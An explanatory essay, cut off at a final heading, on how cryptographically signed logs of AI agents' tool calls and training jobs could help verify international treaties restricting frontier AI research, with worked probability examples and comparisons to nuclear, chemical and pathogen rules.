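# What signed logs of AI agent actions can show about the purpose of the work

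## What does a signed log record and prove?

A signed log of AI agent actions is a running record of what AI systems did on an organisation's computers, written so that later changes can be detected. States may one day agree to limit research that makes AI systems more capable, and signed logs are one proposed way for each state to check that the others are complying. This checking is called verification. The operator is the laboratory, company or state body whose agents appear in the log, and the verifier is the body that reads the log and judges compliance.

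Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement restricting that research takes effect. Scher thinks this would make verification harder in one way and easier in another. Anyone can copy an AI system, and the smaller ones run on consumer hardware, where they are hard to detect. But heavy monitoring of software meets fewer moral and legal objections than heavy monitoring of people. Logs can also capture more of an agent's work, because an agent does all of it on a computer, while a human researcher can have the decisive idea on a walk.

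Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes record-keeping, in which an organisation keeps meeting notes and records of code changes and computing workloads, and hands some of them over on request. Scher rates this as easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. The catalogue also includes a stricter version, a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code, kept for later audit. A signed log of agents' actions extends that idea from the code to each action an agent takes with it.

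As of early December 2026, governments have talks and proposals but no agreement in force that restricts AI research. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety next year, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, had signatures by September but too few ratifications to take effect, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

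### From tool call to log entry

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. Somebody gives it a goal, and it writes text to pursue it. Some of that text is a request to an outside program, such as to open a file, run a script or start a job. Each request is called a tool call. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats.

Many tool calls are trivial, but code runs and training jobs matter more here. A code run executes a program, often just to see whether it works. A training job changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The usual measure of a training job's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses.

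Suppose an agent is working on an optimiser, the part of the training code that decides how far to adjust the parameters after each batch of data. Within half an hour it edits the code, tests the new version and starts a training job with it. The log might then hold these three entries (all invented, with the hashes cut short):

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:02:11 | 09:05:40 | 09:31:02 |
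| Agent | agent-0412 | agent-0412 | agent-0412 |
| Command | edit optimiser.py | run test_optimiser.py | start training job, train.py |
| Hash of code | 5e1c… | 5e1c… | 5e1c… |
| Hash of data | none | 90aa… | c47d… |
| Chips | none | 1 | 8 |
| FLOP | none | 1 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^20 (planned) |
| Chain hash | 3b9f… | a210… | 77c4… |
| Signature | valid | valid | valid |

A verifier can check some of this with arithmetic. Eight chips that each perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second would perform roughly 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). This is the planned amount because the job is only starting, and a later entry would record the amount used.

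The invented job uses far more computation than a consumer's computer could do in a day, but a university group might well run a job of that size. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip), or around 10^21 FLOP in total. The invented job is below that total, so its size is compatible with research that advances the state of the art, but also with many other kinds of work.

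### Hashing, chaining and signing

A hash function, H, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a file with one comma changed gives a completely different one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first. Chaining applies this to the log. For each new entry the logging software computes

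h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)

so that each chain hash depends on its own entry and on the chain hash before it, and through that one on every earlier entry. If somebody goes back and changes the file name in entry 1, then h_1 comes out different, and so do h_2 and h_3. Signing ties the chain to a party. The software signs h_i with a private key, a secret number that only the operator's logging system holds, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the signature belongs to exactly this h_i.

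There is a catch: the operator holds the key. Nothing in the mathematics stops an operator from rewriting entry 1, recomputing every hash after it and signing the lot again. The remedy is to send the newest chain hash to the verifier at short intervals, say every hour. Once the verifier has h_3, a rewritten history will no longer lead to it. The guarantee against alteration therefore starts when the hash leaves the building. The delivery also puts a limit on the dates, since an entry must have existed before the verifier received a hash that depends on it. (The time written inside the entry comes from the operator's own clock.)

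The hashes of code and data work as commitments. The verifier can hold a hash such as 5e1c… without seeing the code, which is useful when the code is a trade secret or a state secret. If the verifier later asks for the file, only the original will match the hash. The operator can still refuse to produce it or claim to have lost it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a regime could presume a violation from such a refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a procedural breach.

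All this depends on the cryptography being secure, which has recently been in question. In early December, the White House repeated that recent discoveries by AI companies related to cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). That statement is about cryptography in general, and it does not rule out a later threat.

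If the cryptography is sound and deliveries are regular, a verifier can establish whose key signed each entry, what order the entries came in, and that nobody has altered them since. The operator therefore cannot later take back what it declared in the log. The signatures don't show that the entries are accurate, because the logging software could write "run test_optimiser.py" while the chip does something else, and the false entry would still get a valid signature.

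Baker and colleagues treat checking whether declarations are true as a separate problem that needs its own equipment. They describe security features inside AI chips that keep traces of what the chips do, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and power meters whose readings a verifier compares with the power the declared work should have used. They add that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. None of this equipment would measure the purpose of the work.

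An accurate log can also be incomplete. Baker and colleagues split verification into two halves, checking declared computing use and searching for undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest challenge of all. From here on, we make the generous assumption that this second half is solved and the log is complete, with an entry for every tool call, code run and training job by the operator's agents. The narrower problem that remains is how much a verifier can conclude from a complete log.

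### Five steps from record to verdict

Going from a log entry to a finding that somebody broke the rules requires five separate claims, and each can be wrong even when the earlier ones are right.

1. The event happened. An agent issued this command at about this time.
2. The computation was of a certain kind, such as training a language model with a new optimiser.
3. It belonged to a particular project.
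4. The project had a particular purpose.
5. The rule forbids it.

For the training job logged as starting at 09:31, the signature and the chain show that the operator recorded the command and has not changed the record since. If the software that wrote the entry can be trusted, the job did start then.

The verifier can be less certain what the computation was. The command names a script called train.py, but operators can call a script anything they like. To learn more, the verifier has to obtain and read the code identified by 5e1c… and the data identified by c47d…, and have some reason to think that the chips ran that code on that data. The signature helps only by preventing anyone from substituting different code or data.

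It is harder still to tell which project the job belongs to. The shared agent name and code hash tie the three entries to one another fairly well, but nothing in them identifies a larger project. The entries record an edit to an optimiser, a short test and a day's training on eight chips. A laboratory trying to make its next large model cheaper to train could leave entries like these, all with valid signatures. So could a hospital supplier fixing a speech-recognition model that keeps failing halfway through training, or a university group checking a published result. The hashes would differ because the code and data would, but nobody can work out a file's contents from its hash, let alone the reason for using it. Only the laboratory's project would count as frontier research, meaning work to make the most capable general-purpose models better or cheaper to train. If an agreement banned such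 research, a verdict on the job would depend entirely on facts that the entries do not contain.

The last step, from purpose to prohibition, requires reading the rule. Scher stays neutral on which research an agreement should ban. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how goals for AI governance could become concrete claims that somebody can check. A verifier may be able to skip some of the steps, depending on how the rule is worded. Scher gives an example of what an automated code reviewer might report to inspectors: "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". Here the reviewer reaches a verdict from the kind of computation alone, without considering the project or its purpose. That inference is sound if the rule bans novel training algorithms whatever their purpose, but not if it bans only work towards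 stronger general-purpose models, because the hospital supplier may need a novel algorithm too.

The uncertainty also accumulates. A verifier who takes the event as certain, and is 90 per cent sure of each of the four later claims given the ones before it, should be about 66 per cent sure of the verdict (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A better signature scheme would not raise that figure, because the calculation already treats the event as certain.

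### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Since the later steps never come with certainty, a verifier needs a way of reasoning in degrees. The base rate is how common violations are before anyone has looked at the evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if there is a violation than if there is none. Bayes' theorem, in its form for odds, joins the two:

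posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are what the verifier should believe after seeing the evidence.

Suppose an operator's agents work on 1,000 projects, of which 10 are forbidden. The prior odds that any one project is forbidden are 1 to 99. The verifier looks for the pattern in the three entries above, an edit to training code followed within the hour by a training job that uses it. If 80 per cent of forbidden projects and 8 per cent of permitted ones show the pattern, the likelihood ratio is 10. The posterior odds for a project that shows it are still only 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. The pattern picks out 8 forbidden projects and about 79 permitted ones, so a verifier who made an accusation each time would be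 wrong in roughly ten cases out of eleven.

A further piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would bring the odds to 100 to 99, about even. Multiplying the odds again is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the old, both among forbidden projects and among permitted ones. Forbidden projects with the pattern, for instance, must be as likely to show the new evidence as forbidden projects without it. Log entries from one piece of work are often not independent in this way. The code run at 09:05 adds almost nothing once the verifier knows about the edit and the training job, because nearly everybody tests code before training with it.

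Nobody knows the real base rate because no such agreement has been in force. The closest available figure is Scher's informal guess that, once frontier AI research became a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it concerns the amount of illegal research worldwide, not the share of one operator's logged projects that break the rules. Still, if the law works at all, violations should be rare among declared projects, and this rarity makes false accusations easy.

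Signing has a limited effect on this calculation. Without it, an operator who wanted to hide a forbidden project could later delete the entry for the edit. If operators did this in three quarters of the forbidden projects that showed the pattern, only 20 per cent of forbidden projects would still show it, against the same 8 per cent of permitted ones, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 10 to 2.5. A signed and chained log keeps the ratio at 10. It cannot raise the ratio further, because the ratio depends on how often forbidden and permitted projects show the pattern, and signing does not change either rate.

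## Would the rule forbid an activity, a purpose or a result?

A log does little to help a verifier establish which project a computation belonged to or what that project was for. Whether the verifier must establish either to reach a verdict depends on how the negotiators worded the rule.

A party breaks an activity-based rule by doing a listed thing, whatever its reason. It breaks a purpose-based rule only if it does the thing for a forbidden end. A result-based rule forbids an outcome, such as a model that can do certain things, and some rules of this kind also forbid work that somebody could have expected to lead there. The rules in this table are invented:

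| Form | Example of a rule | What the log must contain to show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Activity-based | No training job above 10^24 FLOP | The amount of computation in each job |
| Purpose-based | No work on optimisers in order to build stronger general-purpose models | The reason for the work, or facts that leave only one plausible reason |
| Result-based (actual) | No model that passes an agreed test of research skill | The test result, tied to that model |
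| Result-based (expected) | No research likely to make general-purpose models much cheaper to train | The method, and a forecast of its effect in larger jobs |

In the invented log, one field gives the size of the optimiser job, 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, so a verifier can see that it stayed under the FLOP limit. The entries don't record why anybody wanted a new optimiser. A rule about research skill would require a test of the finished model, which the operator may never have run. To judge whether the optimiser is likely to make general-purpose models much cheaper, the verifier would need the code and an expert willing to predict how it performs in a job thousands of times larger. Such predictions are unreliable. Scher cites industry reports that many ideas which do well in small experiments scale poorly.

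A rule that forbids an activity leaves the verifier with fewer claims to establish. With 90 per cent confidence in each of the four claims that follow the event itself, the verifier was about 66 per cent sure of the verdict. If the rule makes the project and the purpose irrelevant, two claims remain and the figure rises to 81 per cent. Better evidence about what the chips computed could raise it further, but it could not settle a question of purpose.

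### A draft agreement that uses all three forms

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement from day to day, overseen by an Executive Council that would at first include only those two countries.

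An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium based on limiting computation. Scher and colleagues think a cap alone would fail, because better algorithms let a smaller training run produce an equally capable model. So they would restrict research as well as training, and they word the two restrictions very differently.

Article VIII, on research, mostly concerns expected results. It restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or would undermine verification. This includes training methods for general-purpose systems that would "significantly increase" their capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation they need, decentralised training methods that would let somebody build ASI outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. The Technical Body's research division sorts restricted research into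 "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "banned" research. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities. That condition matters for our hospital supplier, because the fix for its speech model might work as well on a frontier model.

The article gives no figure for "significantly" or "dramatically", so even a verifier with a complete log and all the code would have to argue about how large the effect would be. The drafters have so far said little more about where to draw the lines. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose publications page listed no paper on the question in early November 2026.

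Article IV, on training, is activity-based and has numbers:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a training job needs no report and no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the job beforehand and hand over access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans the job. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23.

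Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. They estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it.

They chose FLOP as a second-best measure. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and the agreement has to stop a dangerous model from being created.

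### The presumption and the whitelist

Article I of the draft forbids a state to develop artificial superintelligence or to "seek to develop" it. Whether a state is seeking to develop it depends on the state's purpose, so an accused government could reply that it only wanted a better translation system. That reply would fail under Article II, because a state whose AI development exceeds the limits in Article IV without the Technical Body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

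Suppose a log contains a job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the Technical Body has no authorisation on file. The verifier has to establish the size of the job and the absence of the authorisation, and can establish both from records. The aim then follows by definition. Even if the operator was training a weather model, Article II gives it no way to rebut the assumption about its aim, although the agreement has a separate process for disputes.

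The operator can avoid this result by asking for an exception before training. The Technical Body may grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, including self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these can cover training above 10^24 FLOP. The honest weather forecaster therefore has to explain its purpose in advance, when it has good reason to be open, and the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct that purpose later from tool calls.

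The whitelist does something similar for methods. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar optimiser in a job of 10^23 FLOP has to check only whether it is on the list, not whether somebody was trying to advance the frontier. This reverses the usual burden, since above 10^22 FLOP a technique is forbidden until the Technical Body approves it. Using a new method at that scale therefore breaks the rule even if its inventor had innocent motives.

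A log can show such a breach only if it leads the inspector to the code. A hash identifies one exact file, but the list names techniques, and the same technique can be coded in many ways. If the operator fixes a bug in an approved optimiser, the hash changes even though the technique is the same. If the operator changes one line of the update formula, the result may be a new technique. The draft partly addresses this problem by having the Technical Body approve a set of small modifications before training starts. Someone still has to judge what counts as small, but that is a question about code, and two competent inspectors have a fair chance of agreeing on it.

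Neither the whitelist check nor the presumption applies below 10^22 FLOP. The optimiser job is about 36 times too small for inspectors to check against the whitelist, and the presumption covers only development that breaks Article IV. But Article VIII has no minimum size, so testing the new optimiser for a day on eight chips is restricted research if the optimiser would dramatically reduce the cost of training general-purpose models. About half of the innovations in Barnett's estimate would fall into this gap. The draft replaces the question of purpose with a question of fact for large training jobs, but whether a small experiment is restricted still depends on somebody's forecast of its effect on training costs.

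### How weapons treaties word their bans

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, bans an activity regardless of its purpose. Its parties promise not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty includes the second phrase because states had used, or planned to use, nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and a government could otherwise have called a weapons test an excavation. A seismologist who can show that a nuclear explosion took place has therefore shown a breach, although the treaty does not define an explosion and governments have disagreed about very small ones. Scher and colleagues point out that negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because they were hard to detect.

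The Chemical Weapons Convention could not follow this model, since industry uses many of the chemicals that can kill people. It counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water, is not on any of the convention's lists of chemicals, but a stock of it becomes a chemical weapon if its owner intends to gas people with it.

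The convention has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and where inspectors routinely go, but they do not limit the ban. States added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only in 2019, the year after somebody used one in an English city. The ban had covered them all along because nobody could claim a peaceful purpose for them.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that protective or other peaceful purposes cannot justify. It does not list research among the forbidden activities, and the convention has no inspectors. A purpose-based rule can therefore exist for decades without a reliable way to check compliance, which should worry anyone who wants one in an AI agreement.

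### Section T and the question of access

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the closest parallel to a ban on listed research. Its Section T barred Iran from certain activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear bomb. According to an analysis by Brookings, a Washington think tank, the list included using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, which Iran could not do at all. The list also included detonation systems that set off explosives at many points at once and equipment for measuring explosions. These have non-nuclear uses, and Iran could work on them with the approval of the Joint Commission, the body of states that oversaw the deal.

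The design resembles the whitelist. Anyone who worked on multi-point detonators without approval was in breach, and an inspector did not have to prove that the work was for a bomb. But the wording still required some judgement, because the detonators had to be "suitable for a nuclear explosive device".

In 2017 a dispute broke out over whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Iran's nuclear sites, could verify compliance with Section T of the Iran nuclear deal. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters, in an interview carried by the newspaper Business Recorder, that "our tools are limited". He said Iran had promised in other sections to submit declarations or to ensure access, but he saw no such promise in Section T. Russia concluded from this omission that the agency had no authority over the section. Western powers and the agency itself disagreed.

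Critics of the deal considered this a serious defect. Albright (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, complained that the agency's latest quarterly report contained at best a general statement about Section T, while Iranian officials kept saying that military sites were off limits. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that the critics were disputing the agency's powers and had not shown that Iran was breaking its commitments. Brookings found some merit in the criticism but called it exaggerated. It argued that the agency could demand access if evidence of cheating turned up, with a lower burden of proof for nuclear intent, and that the threat of renewed sanctions gave Iran a reason to agree.

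I think both sides had a point. As Brookings argued, listing the activities made intent easier to prove once an inspector had evidence. But Amano was right that nothing in the section obliged Iran to supply that evidence. The dispute ended without a resolution. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in September 2025 RFE/RL's *Iran's Deal With UN Nuclear Watchdog Not Enough To Halt Snapback* described UN sanctions as likely to return. A duty to keep a complete signed log would give an AI verifier the declarations that Amano lacked, so an activity-based rule would be more useful for AI agents than it was for Iranian explosives.

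### Pathogen research and the expected result

American policy on dangerous pathogens has tried several wordings in quick succession. The 2024 policy from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was an expected-result rule, because it applied to research that "may be reasonably anticipated" to involve making or using pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. A scientist who unexpectedly produced a more transmissible virus had not broken the rule if no competent colleague would have foreseen that result.

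The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order requiring OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Service said it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. Stanford's summary for its researchers says the order covered research that could have serious consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" certain outcomes. Seeking is a purpose and achieving is an actual result, so this wording left out the policy's forecast of results.

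The replacement policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It denies federal money to work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if the work could also seriously harm society. That single phrase now covers purpose, actual result and expected result. The policy describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

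The U.S. government narrows the forecast by explaining that research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The lead scientist must make the assessment in writing before applying for money. An independent body reviews the borderline cases and may audit up to a quarter of the negative assessments each year. If the work later appears to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

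These procedures would carry over to AI research fairly well. A log of tool calls contains no forecast, but an agreement could require the operator to enter one, with a signature and a chain hash, before each project starts. The verifier could then see what the operator claimed to expect, and the operator could not revise the forecast after the results came in. A dishonest operator would enter a modest forecast, which is why the procedures include random audits.

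Even with the definition, a ban on risky outcomes can stop work that people want done. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts are concerned the new policy could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

### What can go wrong with each form

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay from 2025, criticises proposals that would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) and define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at all mental work. The lawyer argues that a rule defined by its final outcome cannot apply until the outcome has happened, and that no court would exist after an extinction. The lawyer would instead impose strict liability, meaning liability regardless of intent, for crossing precise thresholds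 that come before the outcome. Export controls already work like this, since a company that ships restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever it intended. The essay also rejects vague definitions, because companies with good lawyers will go as close to an unclear limit as they can, as they do with tax. Ordinary courts can tolerate such definitions because their mistakes are survivable.

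A rule against work that *could* lead to a disaster can apply beforehand if somebody has the job of assessing the risk, as the pathogen policy shows, so the argument about timing goes too far. But the assessors may disagree, and a state accused on the basis of a disputed forecast will find an expert who rejects it.

The lawyer's examples from nuclear control also fit less well than the essay suggests. It cites 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as thresholds in bans. These are the amounts whose disappearance IAEA inspectors aim to detect, and no treaty makes them the limit of what a state may own. As with the chemical schedules, inspectors use the numbers to guide their work under a ban on weapons.

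For AI, the essay suggests thresholds such as the ability to replicate without human help or to deceive systematically, and it dismisses computing limits as a crude substitute that companies would learn to get around. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate capabilities, but they see no way to do so before training. A log cannot resolve this disagreement, because it can only record the result of a capability test after someone has run the test on an existing model.

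Activity-based rules apply earlier, but they become outdated as techniques improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a job of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The research restrictions should slow this, but nobody knows by how much. The whitelist will become too restrictive, because useful and harmless techniques will keep appearing that it does not contain.

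The draft lets the Technical Body change the thresholds, the whitelist and the boundaries of restricted research, and has its research division answer researchers' questions about where those boundaries lie. In an emergency, the body's head can change the thresholds or the boundaries immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China can veto that approval, so a lasting change needs the consent of both rivals, one of which may be benefiting from the loophole. Signed logs help when the rules change because their chain hashes tie each entry to a narrow period. An operator that used a technique after the Technical Body outlawed it could not pretend to have used it earlier.

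Purpose-based rules stay effective longest, as the Novichok case shows, but they miss accidents. Scher and colleagues quote a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, and they object that such language would not stop anybody from making the forbidden thing by accident, which for ASI would be just as bad as making it deliberately. Purposes are also hidden, though courts still convict people of crimes of intent by inferring the intent from what they did. The chemical convention helps inspectors make similar inferences by tying purpose to types and quantities, since someone testing gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes.

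An AI agreement could borrow that test and ask whether the kind and amount of computation fit an operator's declared purpose. A supplier of hospital speech software that logged 10^23 FLOP of training on general text would have to explain why it needed that training. The test would be much weaker for a day's work on eight chips, because that amount fits almost any declared purpose.

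## Which logged patterns point to frontier research?

When the amount of computation is consistent with almost any purpose, a verifier has to look at what changed from one of an operator's jobs to the next and what the agents did with the results.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two kinds of work behind a frontier model. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and supervise the training, while researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. A log records the engineering far better, because it shows a decision about experiments only through the job that follows. Much of the research also looks like maintenance. Anthropic thinks that big new ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. An agent that maintains a hospital's speech-recognition model works in much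 the same way.

Over a few weeks, the logs of a product team and a frontier team should start to differ. A product team usually has one task and a known method. It retrains when new recordings come in, so the hash of the data changes while the hash of the training code stays the same, and it stops when the model is good enough to put into service. A frontier team more often keeps the data fixed and changes the method, so that it can tell whether the new method improved the result. It also discards most of its models. An agent trains one, records its loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) and never runs it again, because the team needed it only to estimate how well the method would work in a much larger model.

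These are tendencies, and research on data doesn't follow them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the computation needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. An agent doing this kind of research would change the data and not the code, as the product team does.

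### Seven patterns and their ordinary explanations

| Pattern in the log | Ordinary explanation | Record that would tell the two apart |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling ladder: the same method trained at rising sizes | A team wants the smallest model that meets its accuracy target | The size it built in the end, and the sizes for which it wanted a forecast |
| Ablation: removing one component at a time | Somebody is looking for the cause of a crash | Whether the agent noted the loss of every variant or stopped at the faulty one |
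| New optimiser or architecture code | A fix for unstable training, or a copy of a published method | A comparison of the code with published methods |
| Tests of general ability instead of one task | A customer is choosing which model to buy | Whose model the agent tested, and whether training resumed after the score came in |
| Generating general reasoning data, such as maths problems with worked solutions | A tutoring company needs exercises | Which training job, if any, later read the file |
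| Building training environments: simulated tasks with automatic scoring | A company is trying out an agent before using it | Whether the scores changed any model's parameters |
| Small results that feed a larger run | A product is moving from prototype to release | The larger run's data, and the range of tasks its model can do |

Much of the evidence about the purpose of reasoning data and training environments comes from later log entries. If an agent writes a million maths problems into a file and a training job lists that file's hash two weeks later, somebody trained a model on the problems. An environment is used for training when a job uses its scores to make high-scoring attempts more likely; otherwise it is only a test. The distinction matters because training on automatically checked answers probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years, according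 to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

Ablations are easier to confuse with harmless work such as debugging. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Its model Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. In a log, these tests would look like an ablation, with many nearly identical jobs that each have one difference.

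A company that does frontier research may also produce new training code when it tests its models. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A verifier would see an agent repeatedly rewriting training code to make it faster, although the purpose was to test the agent. The hash of the starting code could help identify these tests, since they should all begin from the same file.

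People who study AI progress leave the most misleading logs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used ablations and scaling ladders to find out where past progress had come from. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Patel and Han trained models at five sizes between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, fitted curves and scored the models on ten general benchmarks. All the methods in both studies were already public, so an inspector could clear them fairly quickly with access to the code, but not with the job records alone.

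The last row of the table matters most for enforcement. Scher expects anyone who develops a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster to want to use it on large monitored ones, because they have most of the computation. Reviewing the code of every large training job for unfamiliar methods could therefore reveal research that nobody noticed at the time.

### One scaling ladder in full

After the optimiser in the invented log passes its first test, agent-0412 uses it to train language models at six sizes, with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP in total. Eight H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second each, would need about 39 hours for all six runs. The smallest run takes five minutes and the largest 26 hours. All are far below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft agreement would require approval.

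Then the agent runs a short script that reads the six losses and fits a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the computation. E is the loss that would remain however long anybody trained, and the fit supplies A and α. The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as jobs grow. Say the old optimiser has an α of 0.093, which is what Gundlach and colleagues measured for a small model of modern design, and the new one has 0.096 with the same E. If the old optimiser needs 7 per cent more computation to match the new one at 10^18 FLOP, it needs 29 per cent more at 3 × 10^20. At 10^24 FLOP it would need 67 per cent more, provided the curve holds that far.

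A saving of 7 per cent would hardly justify rewriting a training system, but a saving of 67 per cent on a very expensive job would, which is why a laboratory pays for a ladder. The hospital supplier, which might never train above 10^19 FLOP, has little use for a forecast at 10^24. If the script's command includes one, the verifier has some evidence of frontier research, although anyone can extend a curve with a pocket calculator and leave no log entry.

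All the figures that follow are invented. As in the earlier example, an operator has 1,000 projects and 10 are forbidden; here those 10 are the frontier research. If 40 per cent of frontier projects and 2 per cent of other projects run a ladder like this one, the likelihood ratio is 20, and finding a ladder raises the probability that a project is frontier research from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. The next table starts from that 17 per cent and adds a single finding in each row. Its shares are of projects that have already run a ladder.

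| Log field | Finding | Share of frontier projects | Share of other projects | Likelihood ratio | Probability of frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and FLOP | Eight H100s, about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 20% |
| Hash of data | General web text | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 32% |
| Hash of data | Data from one field, such as medical recordings | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Hash of code | Matches no published method | 90% | 30% | 3 | 38% |
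| Hash of code | A published method | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 3% |
| Later jobs | A larger general-purpose job uses the method | 50% | 5% | 10 | 67% |
| Later jobs | No such job so far | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 10% |

The size of the jobs is almost no help in identifying frontier research, because other people run ladders of this size too. Scher also doubts that work can be classified from power draw or memory use, since most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to apply to such readings. The data and code fields are most useful for showing that someone is not doing frontier research. If the operator hands over the files behind the hashes and they show a ladder trained only on medical recordings, the work is very probably medical.

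The most incriminating finding also comes last. A larger job that adopts the optimiser may start months after the ladder, and by then the research is finished. Its absence in the meantime clears nobody. (Multiplying the ratios in different rows would overstate the case, because unpublished methods and later large jobs tend to go together.)

The calculation depends heavily on the guess that only 2 per cent of other projects run ladders. If 10 per cent do, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 4 and the ladder alone gives a probability of about 4 per cent. Nobody has measured this rate across ordinary companies, and it may be rising. Patel and Han mention that Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, published small-model ladders as part of its OLMo 2 training recipe, so a company that follows the recipe might run a ladder just to choose its settings.

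### How much computation an invention takes

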